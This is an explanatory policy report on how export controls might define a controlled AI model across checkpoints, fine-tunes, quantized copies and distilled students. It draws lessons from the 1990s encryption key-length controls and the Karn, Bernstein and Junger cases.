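# Defining the controlled AI model across checkpoints, fine-tunes and distillations

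## What a controlled item is, and why an AI model is hard to pin down as one

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country or reach particular foreigners. They have long covered weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, toxins and computer chips. In January 2025 the United States added AI models to its list of controlled items.

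Every such law must describe the thing it restricts, which is called the controlled item. A lathe can be described physically, by its number of axes and its accuracy, and it changes little after it leaves the factory. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Its developer saves many versions of that file while producing the model, then alters it, compresses it and may use it to train other models. Whoever writes or applies the rule has to decide which of the resulting files the description covers.

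### Lists, licences and classification

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations. With a few exclusions, BIS's *Part 734* applies the regulations to everything located in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American technology or equipment. Not every item they cover needs a licence, so an exporter then checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Classify your item* explains that the first digit gives a broad category (4 is computers), the letter after it a product group, and the last three digits the particular entry. If the regulations cover an item but no entry describes it, the item is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported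 without a licence.

Classification means deciding which entry, if any, describes the item. The exporter can ask the manufacturer, work it out alone (self-classification), or send BIS a formal request. BIS will name the right entry, down to the sub-paragraph, but its answer does not settle whether the item is subject to the regulations at all. A developer unsure whether its model falls under one of the exclusions could not find out this way.

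BIS can also require a licence without relying on the list. It can send one company an "is-informed" letter stating that a specified item needs a licence from then on, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, and its June 2026 order on two Claude models probably used the same power.

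### Goods, software and technology

The list treats goods, software and technology separately. BIS's *Part 772* defines software as a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium, and technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, whether written in a blueprint or spoken in conversation. A commodity is any other article, material or supply. Software is either source code, the text a programmer writes, or object code, which the University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* describes as the compiled file of machine-readable instructions that a processor carries out.

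Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Programmers don't write them, and processors don't execute them as instructions; a separate program reads them and does the arithmetic. They are arguably information necessary to use the model, which would make them technology. In January 2025, BIS classified the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models as technology in a new entry, 4E091, where the E denotes technology.

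Whether weights are classed as technology or object code matters because releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, even though nothing crosses a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Letting the person inspect the material, or talking about it with them, can be enough. The rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*. Citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, and so is object code. A foreign engineer who opens a weights file at an American laboratory may therefore need a licence if weights are technology, but not if they are object code. The 2025 entry made an exception for permanent regular employees of companies from a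 group of favoured countries, according to the National Law Review.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that when a company runs a model on its own servers and sells access over the internet, its customers never receive the weights. A control on weights would then have the odd result of covering the company's foreign staff but not its foreign customers. Rozenshtein distinguishes controlling the weights from controlling dangerous outputs or access to the running model, and finds that controlling the weights fits existing law most cleanly.

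The regulations do not apply to published material. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online code, covers unclassified software and technology available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including through posting on a public internet site. It makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that drive a machine to produce a firearm, but none for AI. The 2025 entry therefore did not control published open-weight models. The exclusion depends on whether the owner has published the file, not on its contents, so publishing a model's weights can take them outside the regulations without any change to the weights themselves.

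### How developers make and alter a model

There is little agreement on what the word "model" covers. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term from academic papers and official documents, and 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, which specifies how to compute with them, and that user interfaces, stored instructions and most filters belong to the surrounding system.

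A large language model begins with pretraining. The network processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next one. After every batch, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Runs are long and machines fail, so developers save checkpoints along the way. Any checkpoint is a complete, working model, though usually weaker than the final version.

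In post-training, the next stage, developers train the weights further on smaller, selected datasets, or by rewarding good answers, so that the model follows instructions, refuses certain requests or does better at a subject such as mathematics. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, stress that pretraining and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in amount, data and effect. There is no mathematical boundary between making a model and altering it. In the three families of fine-tuned models they plotted, fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original training compute.

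Anyone who holds the weights of a finished model can keep changing it. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) list 48 techniques for doing so. They complain that even "fine-tuning" has no fixed meaning, since some people use it for retraining every weight and others for training a small add-on. Four techniques matter most for export control.

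- An adapter is a small file of extra weights that someone trains while the original stays frozen, and then attaches to it. Sun and colleagues count it as part of the model, because it does nothing on its own.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. The copy takes up less memory and usually behaves almost like the original.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one, often by averaging.
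- Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. The student can have a different architecture and need not contain a single one of the teacher's weights. Whoever can collect enough of the teacher's answers can attempt it.

Safeguards can be inside or outside the model. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests may be encoded in the weights, while a filter that screens questions and answers is separate from them. Companies nevertheless sell the combination under one name and call it a model. Sun and colleagues find this confusion in the companies' own documents. OpenAI issued a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, whereas Google's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering.

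### Counting training compute

Several rules sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Developers rarely measure it directly. They estimate it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the network takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the corrections to the weights takes roughly four more.

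The word "active" matters for the mixture-of-experts design, in which the network holds many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters on any one token. It needs as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model, but enough memory for all 47 billion. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compared the formula, using active parameters, with a fuller count for such designs and found the ratio close to one. The formula also matches an official figure for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The European Commission's experts put its training at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion gives the same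 number.

The inputs to the formula are less settled. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, counts pretraining, distillation and supervised fine-tuning but leaves out reinforcement learning (training by reward), and it warns that the stages counted differ for the other models in its comparison. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts reinforcement learning, including the compute the model uses to generate text for practice. When some weights are frozen during training, as with an adapter, *Hugging Carbon* (2026) applies a separate factor to them. Two careful engineers could therefore report different totals for the same model, and near a legal threshold the difference might decide whether the exporter needs a licence.

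### Model A and its six relatives

Definitions can be compared on equal terms by applying them to an invented case, Model A and its six relatives. Model A is a closed-weight mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 trillion parameters, 500 billion of them active, and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 500 billion × 50 trillion, or 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is somewhat above the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

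| Relative | What it is | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A checkpoint saved at 60% of training, after 30 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^25 |
| (b) | A fine-tune of A | A's 1.5 × 10^26, plus 5 × 10^24 |
| (c) | A 4-bit copy of A | A's, with little or nothing added |
| (d) | A copy of A with a small adapter | A's, plus a very small amount |
| (e) | A 70-billion-parameter student, trained on 10 trillion tokens that A wrote | 4.2 × 10^24 |
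| (f) | A's weights, sold as two products with different safeguards | A's, for both products |

The fine-tune (b) adds only about 3% to A's compute, but that is enough for some 1.7 trillion tokens of further training. At 16 bits per weight, A fills five terabytes; the 4-bit copy (c) fills a quarter of that, so it is easier to move. The student (e), whose parameters are all active, took under 3% of the compute used to train A. But generating the 10 trillion tokens it trained on took A about 10^25 operations, at two operations per active parameter per token, which is more than twice the compute of the student's own training. Whether a rule counts those operations, and for which model, depends on how the rule is drafted.

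### Same file, same origin, same behaviour

Is any of the six "the same model" as A? The answer depends on the kind of sameness in question.

Sameness of file is the strictest test and the easiest to check, since a computer can compare two files number by number. Only (f) clearly passes. The adapter copy (d) is harder to classify because it contains A's file unchanged plus a second, much smaller file, which an exporter could send separately.

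Sameness of origin concerns lineage, the record of which earlier models went into making a given one. Five of the relatives come from Model A in some way, including the student, which shares no weights with it. The checkpoint existed before A was finished, so A descends from it, and a rule on "models derived from Model A", read literally, would not cover the checkpoint. Merges raise the question of how much of a model must come from A for the rule to apply. BIS generally doesn't apply its controls to foreign-made software when the controlled American software in it makes up less than 10% or 25% of its value, depending on the destination. It is hard to see how anyone would value one model's share in an average of several.

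Comparing models by behaviour can give different results from comparing them by weights or origin. The 4-bit copy behaves nearly the same as A, although almost every stored number has changed. The two products in (f) have identical weights, yet one may answer a question that the other blocks. A rival company's model, trained from scratch, could match A on every test without being derived from it.

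Behaviour is not reliable evidence of origin either. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes someone who fine-tunes an openly released image model, sells access to the result in breach of the licence, and claims that it is a different model. Fine-tuning may have removed the traces in its images that would identify the original. The paper also considers the opposite fraud, in which a seller passes off an altered model as the original.

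American law contains parts of more than one answer. Under a note to the definition of technology in BIS's rules, the "modification of the design of an existing item creates a new item", so the fine-tune (b) is arguably a new item that needs its own classification. Yet a note on foreign-made model weights keeps weights in entry 4E091 after fine-tuning or quantization. That note was still in the regulations in August 2026, although Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule behind it. The two notes are compatible, since a new item can fall under the old entry, but it took an express provision to settle the point.

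### What a good definition has to do

Legal scholars have developed general tests for definitions of this kind. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that lawmakers should start from the risks they want to reduce and name the techniques, applications or capabilities that cause them, instead of building rules on the term "artificial intelligence". Sun and colleagues add two administrative requirements. A non-specialist should be able to decide from the text alone whether something is covered, and each element of the definition should correspond to something observable or documented. For a definition that governs model transfers, these tests amount to four requirements.

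A definition should cover what is dangerous. If A can help an attacker break into a power grid, the 4-bit copy very probably can too, so a rule that does not cover the copy achieves little.

The definition should also exclude harmless models. Suppose the student (e) had learned from A only to sort customer complaints. A rule that controlled all of a model's descendants would require a licence for this student and thousands of models like it, placing some burden on exporters and the officials who read the applications.

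The exporter must be able to apply the definition before the transfer, since nobody can recall a copied file. This is a reason to base it on facts already on record at that point, such as a name, a file or a count of operations, rather than on properties that emerge only after months of testing. Sun and colleagues also want legal definitions to describe what a thing does rather than how it works. For AI models, that is hard to reconcile with deciding before the transfer, because finding out what a model does takes time.

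Finally, a definition should be hard to evade. Pistillo and Villalobos show how a developer could stay under a compute line by heavily fine-tuning a smaller model or by training a new one from an existing teacher, and they suggest that regulators assume such reuse can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. California's legislature tried to close some of these routes in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Besides large models, the bill covered their "derivatives": unmodified copies, copies altered after training by means other than fine-tuning, copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and copies combined with other software. Setting aside the bill's cost conditions, that list would have included (b), (c), (d) and (f). The bill would not have covered the checkpoint (a), which is not a copy of the finished model and, at 9 × 10^25 operations,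 falls just under the main line of 10^26. Nor would it have covered the student, which is not a copy of any model and, at 4.2 × 10^24 operations, is far below that line.

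## Key length: how the encryption threshold was set and how it lost its force

The thresholds in Senate Bill 1047 were counts of operations. In the 1990s, American officials had already tried to control encryption software by a single number, the length of its key. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone holding the right key can read it. Soldiers, spies and diplomats had long been nearly its only users, and the State Department kept all of it on the Munitions List, alongside weapons. Once banks and software companies wanted it too, officials needed a way to decide which encryption could be exported. They relied largely on key length from 1992, but by 2000 they had stopped using it as the main test.

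### Why key length made a convenient line

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. In a symmetric cipher, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the message. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys until one works, which on average means trying half of them. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 7.2 × 10^16, which is 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38.

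Diffie and Landau (2005) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that officials hoped to tell military ciphers from civilian ones by their strength, much as one might sort guns by calibre. They think the idea was flawed from the start, because a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. Because key length measured strength and not purpose, the government added exemptions, which the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes. For example, products built only for banking could use keys of any length, and American companies could usually get a licence to use strong encryption in their own foreign offices.

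Key length worked well as an administrative test, though. The designer chose it, so the exporter always knew it. Officials could also check it. The State Department sent the exporter test data and a random key, and the exporter encrypted the data with its product. If the result matched the known answer, the product qualified automatically.

### The 40-bit arrangement of 1992

Encryption was very hard to sell abroad because it was on the Munitions List. Each export needed its own licence naming the final customer, and software companies that sold through dealers often didn't know who that was. In 1992 the government agreed to move some products to the Commerce Department's list, where it would review each product only once. Diffie and Landau describe a deal between the Commerce Department, the software company RSA Data Security and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign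 communications. The National Research Council reproduces an NSA chronology that instead credits a trade body, the Software Publishers Association.

To qualify, mass-market software had to use RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with 40-bit keys. It could not encrypt the same data with both. It also had to prevent users and other programs from changing the cipher or lengthening the key. The method by which two computers agreed on a key was limited to 512 bits if it used public-key cryptography and 64 bits if it did not. The State Department published these terms in a newsletter, *Defense Trade News*, and could change them without asking for public comment.

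The Council's committee, sixteen experts convened at the request of Congress, was "unable to find a specific analytical basis" for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The limit can't have fully satisfied either businesses or intelligence agencies. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month, which made such encryption useless for protecting product plans or personnel records. But even weak encryption was a nuisance to an intelligence agency if enough people used it, because interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, too little time to find the key to each one.

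Outsiders soon showed how weak 40-bit keys were. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, recovered a fictitious customer's details from an order sent to Netscape's online shop in "secure" mode. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days after searching a little over half the possibilities. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer. A year later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 networked workstations to find a 40-bit key that RSA had set as a public challenge. The search took three and a half hours.

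### 56 bits, in exchange for a promise

The next length up was 56 bits, used by the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977 for its own sensitive but unclassified data. In 1996 the Council's committee recommended that DES products be easy to export. It also wanted the threshold to rise periodically as technology improved, Tech Monitor reported at the time.

*Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, issued on 30 December 1996 by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Control List. It let manufacturers export products with "56-bit key length DES or equivalent strength" if they submitted a satisfactory plan for building or selling key-recovery products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Manufacturers had to show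 progress every six months, and the arrangement would end on 31 December 1998.

This does not look like a finding that 56-bit encryption was safe to export. Officials would have had no reason to demand a plan if they thought the exports were safe, and a plan to build something else did not make the exports any less dangerous. They were using permission to export as leverage. The same rule exempted encryption from the normal requirement that Commerce consider whether foreign buyers can get an equivalent product elsewhere, because President Clinton had determined that encryption exports could do harm even when equivalent products were available abroad.

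### The machine that broke DES

RSA Laboratories ran a series of public contests to break DES. According to the publisher O'Reilly, the early winners were volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet, in teams of up to 22,000 people with more than 50,000 processors. Their best time was 39 days.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group that opposed the export rules, won the contest with a single machine. It took less than a year and under $250,000 to build, and according to EFF it tested more than 88 billion keys a second for 56 hours before it found the right one. Rambus, a chip company that later bought one of the firms behind the design, gives a slightly higher speed and notes that most of the money went on one-time research and design. A second machine would therefore have cost much less. In January 1999 EFF and Distributed.Net, a worldwide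 network of volunteers, together searched more than 240 billion keys a second and finished in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

The 1998 result was partly luck. At 88 billion keys a second, a machine can try about 1.8 × 10^16 keys in 56 hours, a quarter of the total. Trying all of them would have taken nine and a half days. The table shows how long trying every key would take at two of the speeds above, assuming, for comparison, that each machine could have run any cipher at the same rate.

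| Key length | 1996 graphics computer (830,000 keys a second) | 1998 DES machine (88 billion keys a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 15 days | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | about 2,750 years | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | about 700,000 years | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | about 10^25 years | about 10^20 years |

### How officials stopped relying on key length

In September 1998, two months after the contest, the government announced that it would drop the key-recovery plans. A rule published in the Federal Register (1998) on 31 December then allowed companies to export most 56-bit products, after a technical review, to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. It also allowed them to sell products with keys of any length to foreign subsidiaries of American companies almost anywhere, and to insurers, medical organisations and online merchants in a listed group of countries.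 Merchants could use the software to take orders and payments, but not for general messaging.

In the same year, the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates its members' export controls, agreed to stop controlling mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. American negotiators had wanted the other members to restrict everything with longer keys. But members apply the common list at their own discretion, and several had never restricted encryption.

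The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), in force from 14 January, went much further. After a review, a company could export encryption products "of any key length" to non-government customers in every country except the seven. It could also sell "retail" products to foreign governments. Whether a product was retail depended on its functions, sales volume and distribution, whether customers could modify it, and how much support they needed. Selling any other product to a foreign government still required a licence.

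Officials now had to define terms such as "retail" and "government." Diffie and Landau point out that the rule's meaning of "retail" differed from the ordinary one, and that it was unclear whether a partly state-owned telephone company counted as a government. The rule expressly settled some of these cases by excluding telephone companies and banks from government customers and including a state-owned arms manufacturer. Key length had been a poor guide to who would use a product and for what. The new tests were closer to what intelligence agencies cared about, but harder to apply.

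### The old numbers in today's rules

The thresholds are still in the regulations. In Category 5 Part 2 of the Commerce Control List, entry 5A002.a covers products with "in excess of 56 bits of symmetric key length, or equivalent". BIS's *Key Length* gives the threshold for public-key methods as 512 bits, or 112 bits for those based on elliptic curves. A product at or below these lengths is outside 5A002.a and may be EAR99. Modern products commonly use symmetric keys of 128 or 256 bits, so the threshold now separates nearly all current encryption from a few obsolete ciphers. A product's classification therefore depends mostly on other criteria in the rules, such as whether information security is its primary function.

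Factoring has advanced well past the fixed 512-bit threshold. RSA, the best-known public-key method, relies on a large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. An international team first factored a 512-bit RSA number in August 1999, five months before the 2000 rule kept the 512-bit threshold. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis, who works at the AI company Anthropic, factored an 896-bit RSA number with the help of the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that he used idle graphics processors and that the previous record, 862 bits, had been set 16 days earlier.

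An extra bit adds much less security to an RSA key than to a symmetric one, because there are far better ways to factor a number than trying every divisor. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that the 862-bit number is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit key, the usual size today, is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than the 896-bit record. The standard running-time formula for the best classical method gives the same figure, and by that formula the 896-bit number is about 250,000 times harder to factor than a 512-bit one. Yet a product that uses a 600-bit RSA key is still above the legal threshold. Even 1024-bit keys are becoming less safe. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers,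 found cheaper ways to attack them in November 2026.

### Why the threshold gave way

Cheaper computing explains only part of why the threshold lost its force. If the cost of a calculation halved every eighteen months, five or six more bits would have kept an exportable key as hard to break in 2000 as it had been in 1992. Officials instead raised the limit from 40 bits to 56, then to 64 for mass-market products, and then removed it for most customers. The key-breaking demonstrations made the weakness of short keys public at a time when companies were asking customers to type credit-card numbers into web pages. Specialists already knew of the weakness, since a patient person with a home computer could break a 40-bit key when the government approved that length.

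By then customers wanted 128 bits. Diffie and Landau say that users were unmoved by the technical argument that there was no point in making the cipher stronger than the system around it, because strong ciphers seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak ones. Raising the limit on a schedule, as the Council's committee had proposed, would probably have failed too, because any limit low enough to help the NSA would have been far below what buyers expected.

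American companies also feared losing those buyers to foreign competitors, and the two sides cited conflicting surveys on this. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 American and foreign encryption products by March 1996. A government study published that January found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer. Both may have been right, because there were plenty of specialised foreign products but hardly any foreign rivals to the American office programs and browsers that people already used, and most people will not install a separate program to encrypt their mail. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption but had done nothing about major powers that made their own. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complains that when studies turned up hundreds of foreign products,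 the administration switched to arguing that the products were no good.

The software companies' own interests probably mattered most. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing a weaker version for export was expensive, and foreign customers could see that they were getting an inferior product. Many companies sold the weak version to everyone, so the export rules reduced security inside the United States as well. Congress began considering the companies' complaint in 1996. By September 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed all five House committees responsible for it and was heading for a vote. Vice President Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, then announced that the government would change the rules itself. This kept Congress from deciding the matter and also helped the government in court, where a judge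 later agreed that the new rules had made a free-speech challenge over published source code moot.

In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to about ten close partners. This forced the United States to loosen its own controls further, and in July it dropped its licence requirement for exports to the same countries.

Diffie and Landau nevertheless count the policy as a success for forty of its fifty years. For most of that time, few people outside government wanted encryption, and only a handful of companies made it. The key-length threshold came only at the end, when both demand and the number of suppliers had grown.

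### Products designed around the line

While the threshold lasted, companies designed products to fit it. In 1996 Lotus released an international edition of Notes, its email and office program, with 64-bit keys. The program encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the NSA could read them, and attached them to each message. The agency then had to search for only the other 40 bits, while any other eavesdropper had to search for all 64, which took about 17 million times as much work. The product's effective key length therefore depended on who was attacking it. This arrangement satisfied the government, but foreign customers had to trust that nobody else would gain the NSA's access.

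Repeated encryption was a cruder way around the 40-bit limit. A program could encrypt a message with one 40-bit key and then encrypt the result with another, for a total of 80 key bits. But an attacker who has one message in both plain and encrypted form can work forwards from the plain text with every possible first key, work backwards from the encrypted text with every possible second key, and look for a match. This takes about 2^41 operations rather than 2^80, though it needs a great deal of storage. A third round would have defeated this shortcut and made the message far harder to read. The Bureau of Export Administration anticipated repeated encryption and, in the 1996 version of the terms for 40-bit software, barred products from running data through both approved ciphers in turn or through either one more than once.

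Companies could take an even simpler route by selling a program without encryption but with a socket, a standard opening where the customer could plug in a cipher bought elsewhere. The State Department and the NSA also treated these programs as encryption products, although the regulations did not mention them. Companies knew about the practice and disliked having to rely on an unwritten rule.

Export-grade ciphers also remained in use after the law that had produced them was gone. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on which cipher to use. Websites in the 1990s offered weak options so that exported browsers could connect, and many still offered them in 2015. In March of that year, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker positioned between the browser and the website changed the browser's opening request into a request for export-grade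 encryption. The website then sent a 512-bit RSA key, which browsers with a certain bug accepted. The attacker could factor that key for about $100 of rented computing and read the traffic.

Logjam, disclosed two months later, did much the same to Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. The flaw was in the protocol itself rather than in particular browsers. Because many websites shared the same 512-bit number, researchers could break individual connections in about a minute after about a week of preparatory calculations for that number. Nobody had needed export-grade ciphers for fifteen years, but each website's operator had to remove them, and few had a reason to think about it.

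### Key length and training compute

In a well-designed cipher, key length determines how much work an attacker must do, which is what officials cared about. Two good 56-bit ciphers are about equally hard to break by trying keys. An AI rule based on training compute uses a similar threshold, such as 10^26 operations, but it measures the developer's work. The resulting model's capability also depends on the data, the training methods and whatever the developer does afterwards, so two models trained with 10^26 operations may differ widely in what they can do.

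Training compute is also harder to check than key length. The State Department could confirm a 40-bit key by testing the product, but no comparable test on finished weights reveals how many tokens the developer trained the model on, so an official has to rely on the developer's records. Cutting a cipher's key from 128 bits to 40 necessarily weakens it, but a student model such as (e), trained with under 3% of Model A's compute, might keep a good deal of A's ability.

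Technical progress also has opposite effects on the two thresholds. As computers became cheaper, 40-bit products became easier for the NSA to read, so allowing them worried the agency less each year. If developers learn to get more from the same compute, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable and therefore more worrying.

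## When changed software is still the same item: lessons from encryption classification

Officials had to decide what a product was before they could measure its key length. A cipher can be a printed listing, a text file on a disk, a compiled program or one part of a much larger program. During the 1990s exporters asked the State and Commerce Departments about these forms, and three of them challenged the answers in court. BIS later wrote detailed rules on parts, updates and new versions. These rules are probably the best precedent for deciding which checkpoints, fine-tunes and distillations of an AI model a control covers.

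### A book and a disk with the same code

In February 1994 Philip Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. Within three weeks the department replied that it did not control the book. According to the government's *Defendants' Statement of Material Facts*, the reason was that the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a munition and rejected two appeals, and Karn sued.

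Although the code on the disk was as public as the code on paper, the State Department argued that its public-domain exemption covered only "technical data", and that encryption code on a machine-readable disk was software. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such classifications, including the decision that a particular item matched a description on the list. He could still hear constitutional claims, but he required only a rational reason for treating the book and the disk differently. He found one in Karn's concession that the code took more time and work to use from the book, since someone first had to type or scan it.

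Karn also pointed out that the disk couldn't encrypt anything until someone compiled the code, and that foreigners could already get the code elsewhere. The judge thought neither point mattered. In his view, it was up to the President to decide whether more copies abroad would harm national security.

The Commerce Department took over the case along with the rest of civilian encryption at the end of 1996. Lewis, the Commerce official who classified the disk again, relied on the copy the State Department already had and did not receive a new one from Karn. He reached the same result under a different list.

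Commerce still did not control printed source code, though it reserved the right to restrict listings that a scanner could read. In 1997 the company that made PGP, a program for encrypting email, published its source code as a set of books. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages, corrected the errors and released a working international edition. Printed code took more effort to use than an electronic copy, but a few dozen determined people could manage it.

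For AI models, the nearest equivalent of the book is a published paper explaining how a developer trained a model, and the nearest equivalent of the disk is the weights file. The judge's reasoning fits this pair better than it fitted Karn's. Someone with Schneier's book needed some days of typing to reproduce what was on the disk, while someone with a thorough paper on Model A would still need the training data and 1.5 × 10^26 operations to reproduce the weights. Model A's weights would fill more than three billion pages at 750 numbers a page, so printing them is impractical. An adapter with ten million weights would need about 13,000 pages, roughly twice as many as PGP.

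### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle to make a point about classification. The government restricted ciphers but not hash functions, which condense a message into a short fingerprint. Snuffle turned a hash function into a cipher with a few lines of code. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department about Snuffle's two source files and a paper describing the method. According to the later court ruling, *970825 decision* (1997), the department classified Snuffle as a munition even though it was not part of any finished product.

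In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. She reached the same conclusion about Commerce's new rules in August 1997. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but stressed that it was not holding all software to be expressive. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before they did.

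Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence to export the programs in electronic form. A district judge sided with the government in 1998, reasoning that people mostly use source code to make computers do things. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that what the code does affects how far the government may restrict it.

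None of these rulings decided whether source code and the program compiled from it are the same item. The government made the question less urgent by dropping most controls on published code. Its January 2000 rule, as posted by EFF, let people put source code on the internet and stated that doing so did not count as knowingly exporting it to a prohibited country. A rule in the Federal Register (2000) that October extended the release to object code made from such source code, if the publisher charged no more than the cost of copying. Object code sold for money remained under a separate provision, so price alone could put two identical compiled files under different rules.

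Model weights are closer to object code than to source code in this respect, because programmers do not read them to learn an idea, though researchers do study them. *Bernstein* and *Junger* would probably help a developer less in challenging a control on weights than in challenging one on training code.

### Products with a missing or locked part

In the 1990s, officials treated programs designed to accept added encryption as encryption products, though they had no written rule for doing so. BIS now has one in its *Definitions of Terms*, which describes an "open cryptographic interface" as a mechanism designed to let a customer or other party insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. An interface is not open if it offers only a fixed set of ciphers, if it is a general-purpose interface that also accepts encryption, or if the manufacturer must digitally sign the added code before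 it will run.

According to BIS, a product with an open interface, which lets customers add their own encryption, needs a licence for every customer outside a list of favoured countries. A company can sell an ordinary finished program with 256-bit keys in most of the world without a licence. The stricter rule for open interfaces makes some sense, because officials can examine a finished program but can't know what encryption a customer will add.

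Netscape's browser raised the opposite problem, since the strong cipher was already inside. The company made a full-strength edition for North America and an international one limited to 40-bit keys. *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997) explains that the international browser's cipher functions had no inherent limit on key length. The browser generated 40 secret bits and filled the rest of the key with data sent unencrypted. McKay's free program, Fortify, changed the browser to use 128 secret bits. *Fortify for Netscape* (Webster, 1998) carries an announcement from Sydney of a version for Windows and several kinds of Unix.

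Netscape also shipped strong encryption abroad with official approval. The mailing-list message *Re: Fortify* (1998) quotes a notice in which Netscape told foreign customers that all its browsers now contained strong encryption, but that it worked only with particular servers approved for export. American and Canadian users could download a version in which it always worked. Netscape dropped the separate versions after the January 2000 rule, when it offered 128-bit browsers worldwide in 23 languages (InternetNews, *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*).

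Officials mostly judged the browser as Netscape shipped it, rather than as a user could easily modify it, since they approved copies that included the strong cipher but locked it. But the 1992 terms for 40-bit software had required manufacturers to stop users from lengthening the key, so officials also cared about what happened after the sale. They seem to have expected the lock to be harder to break than it was.

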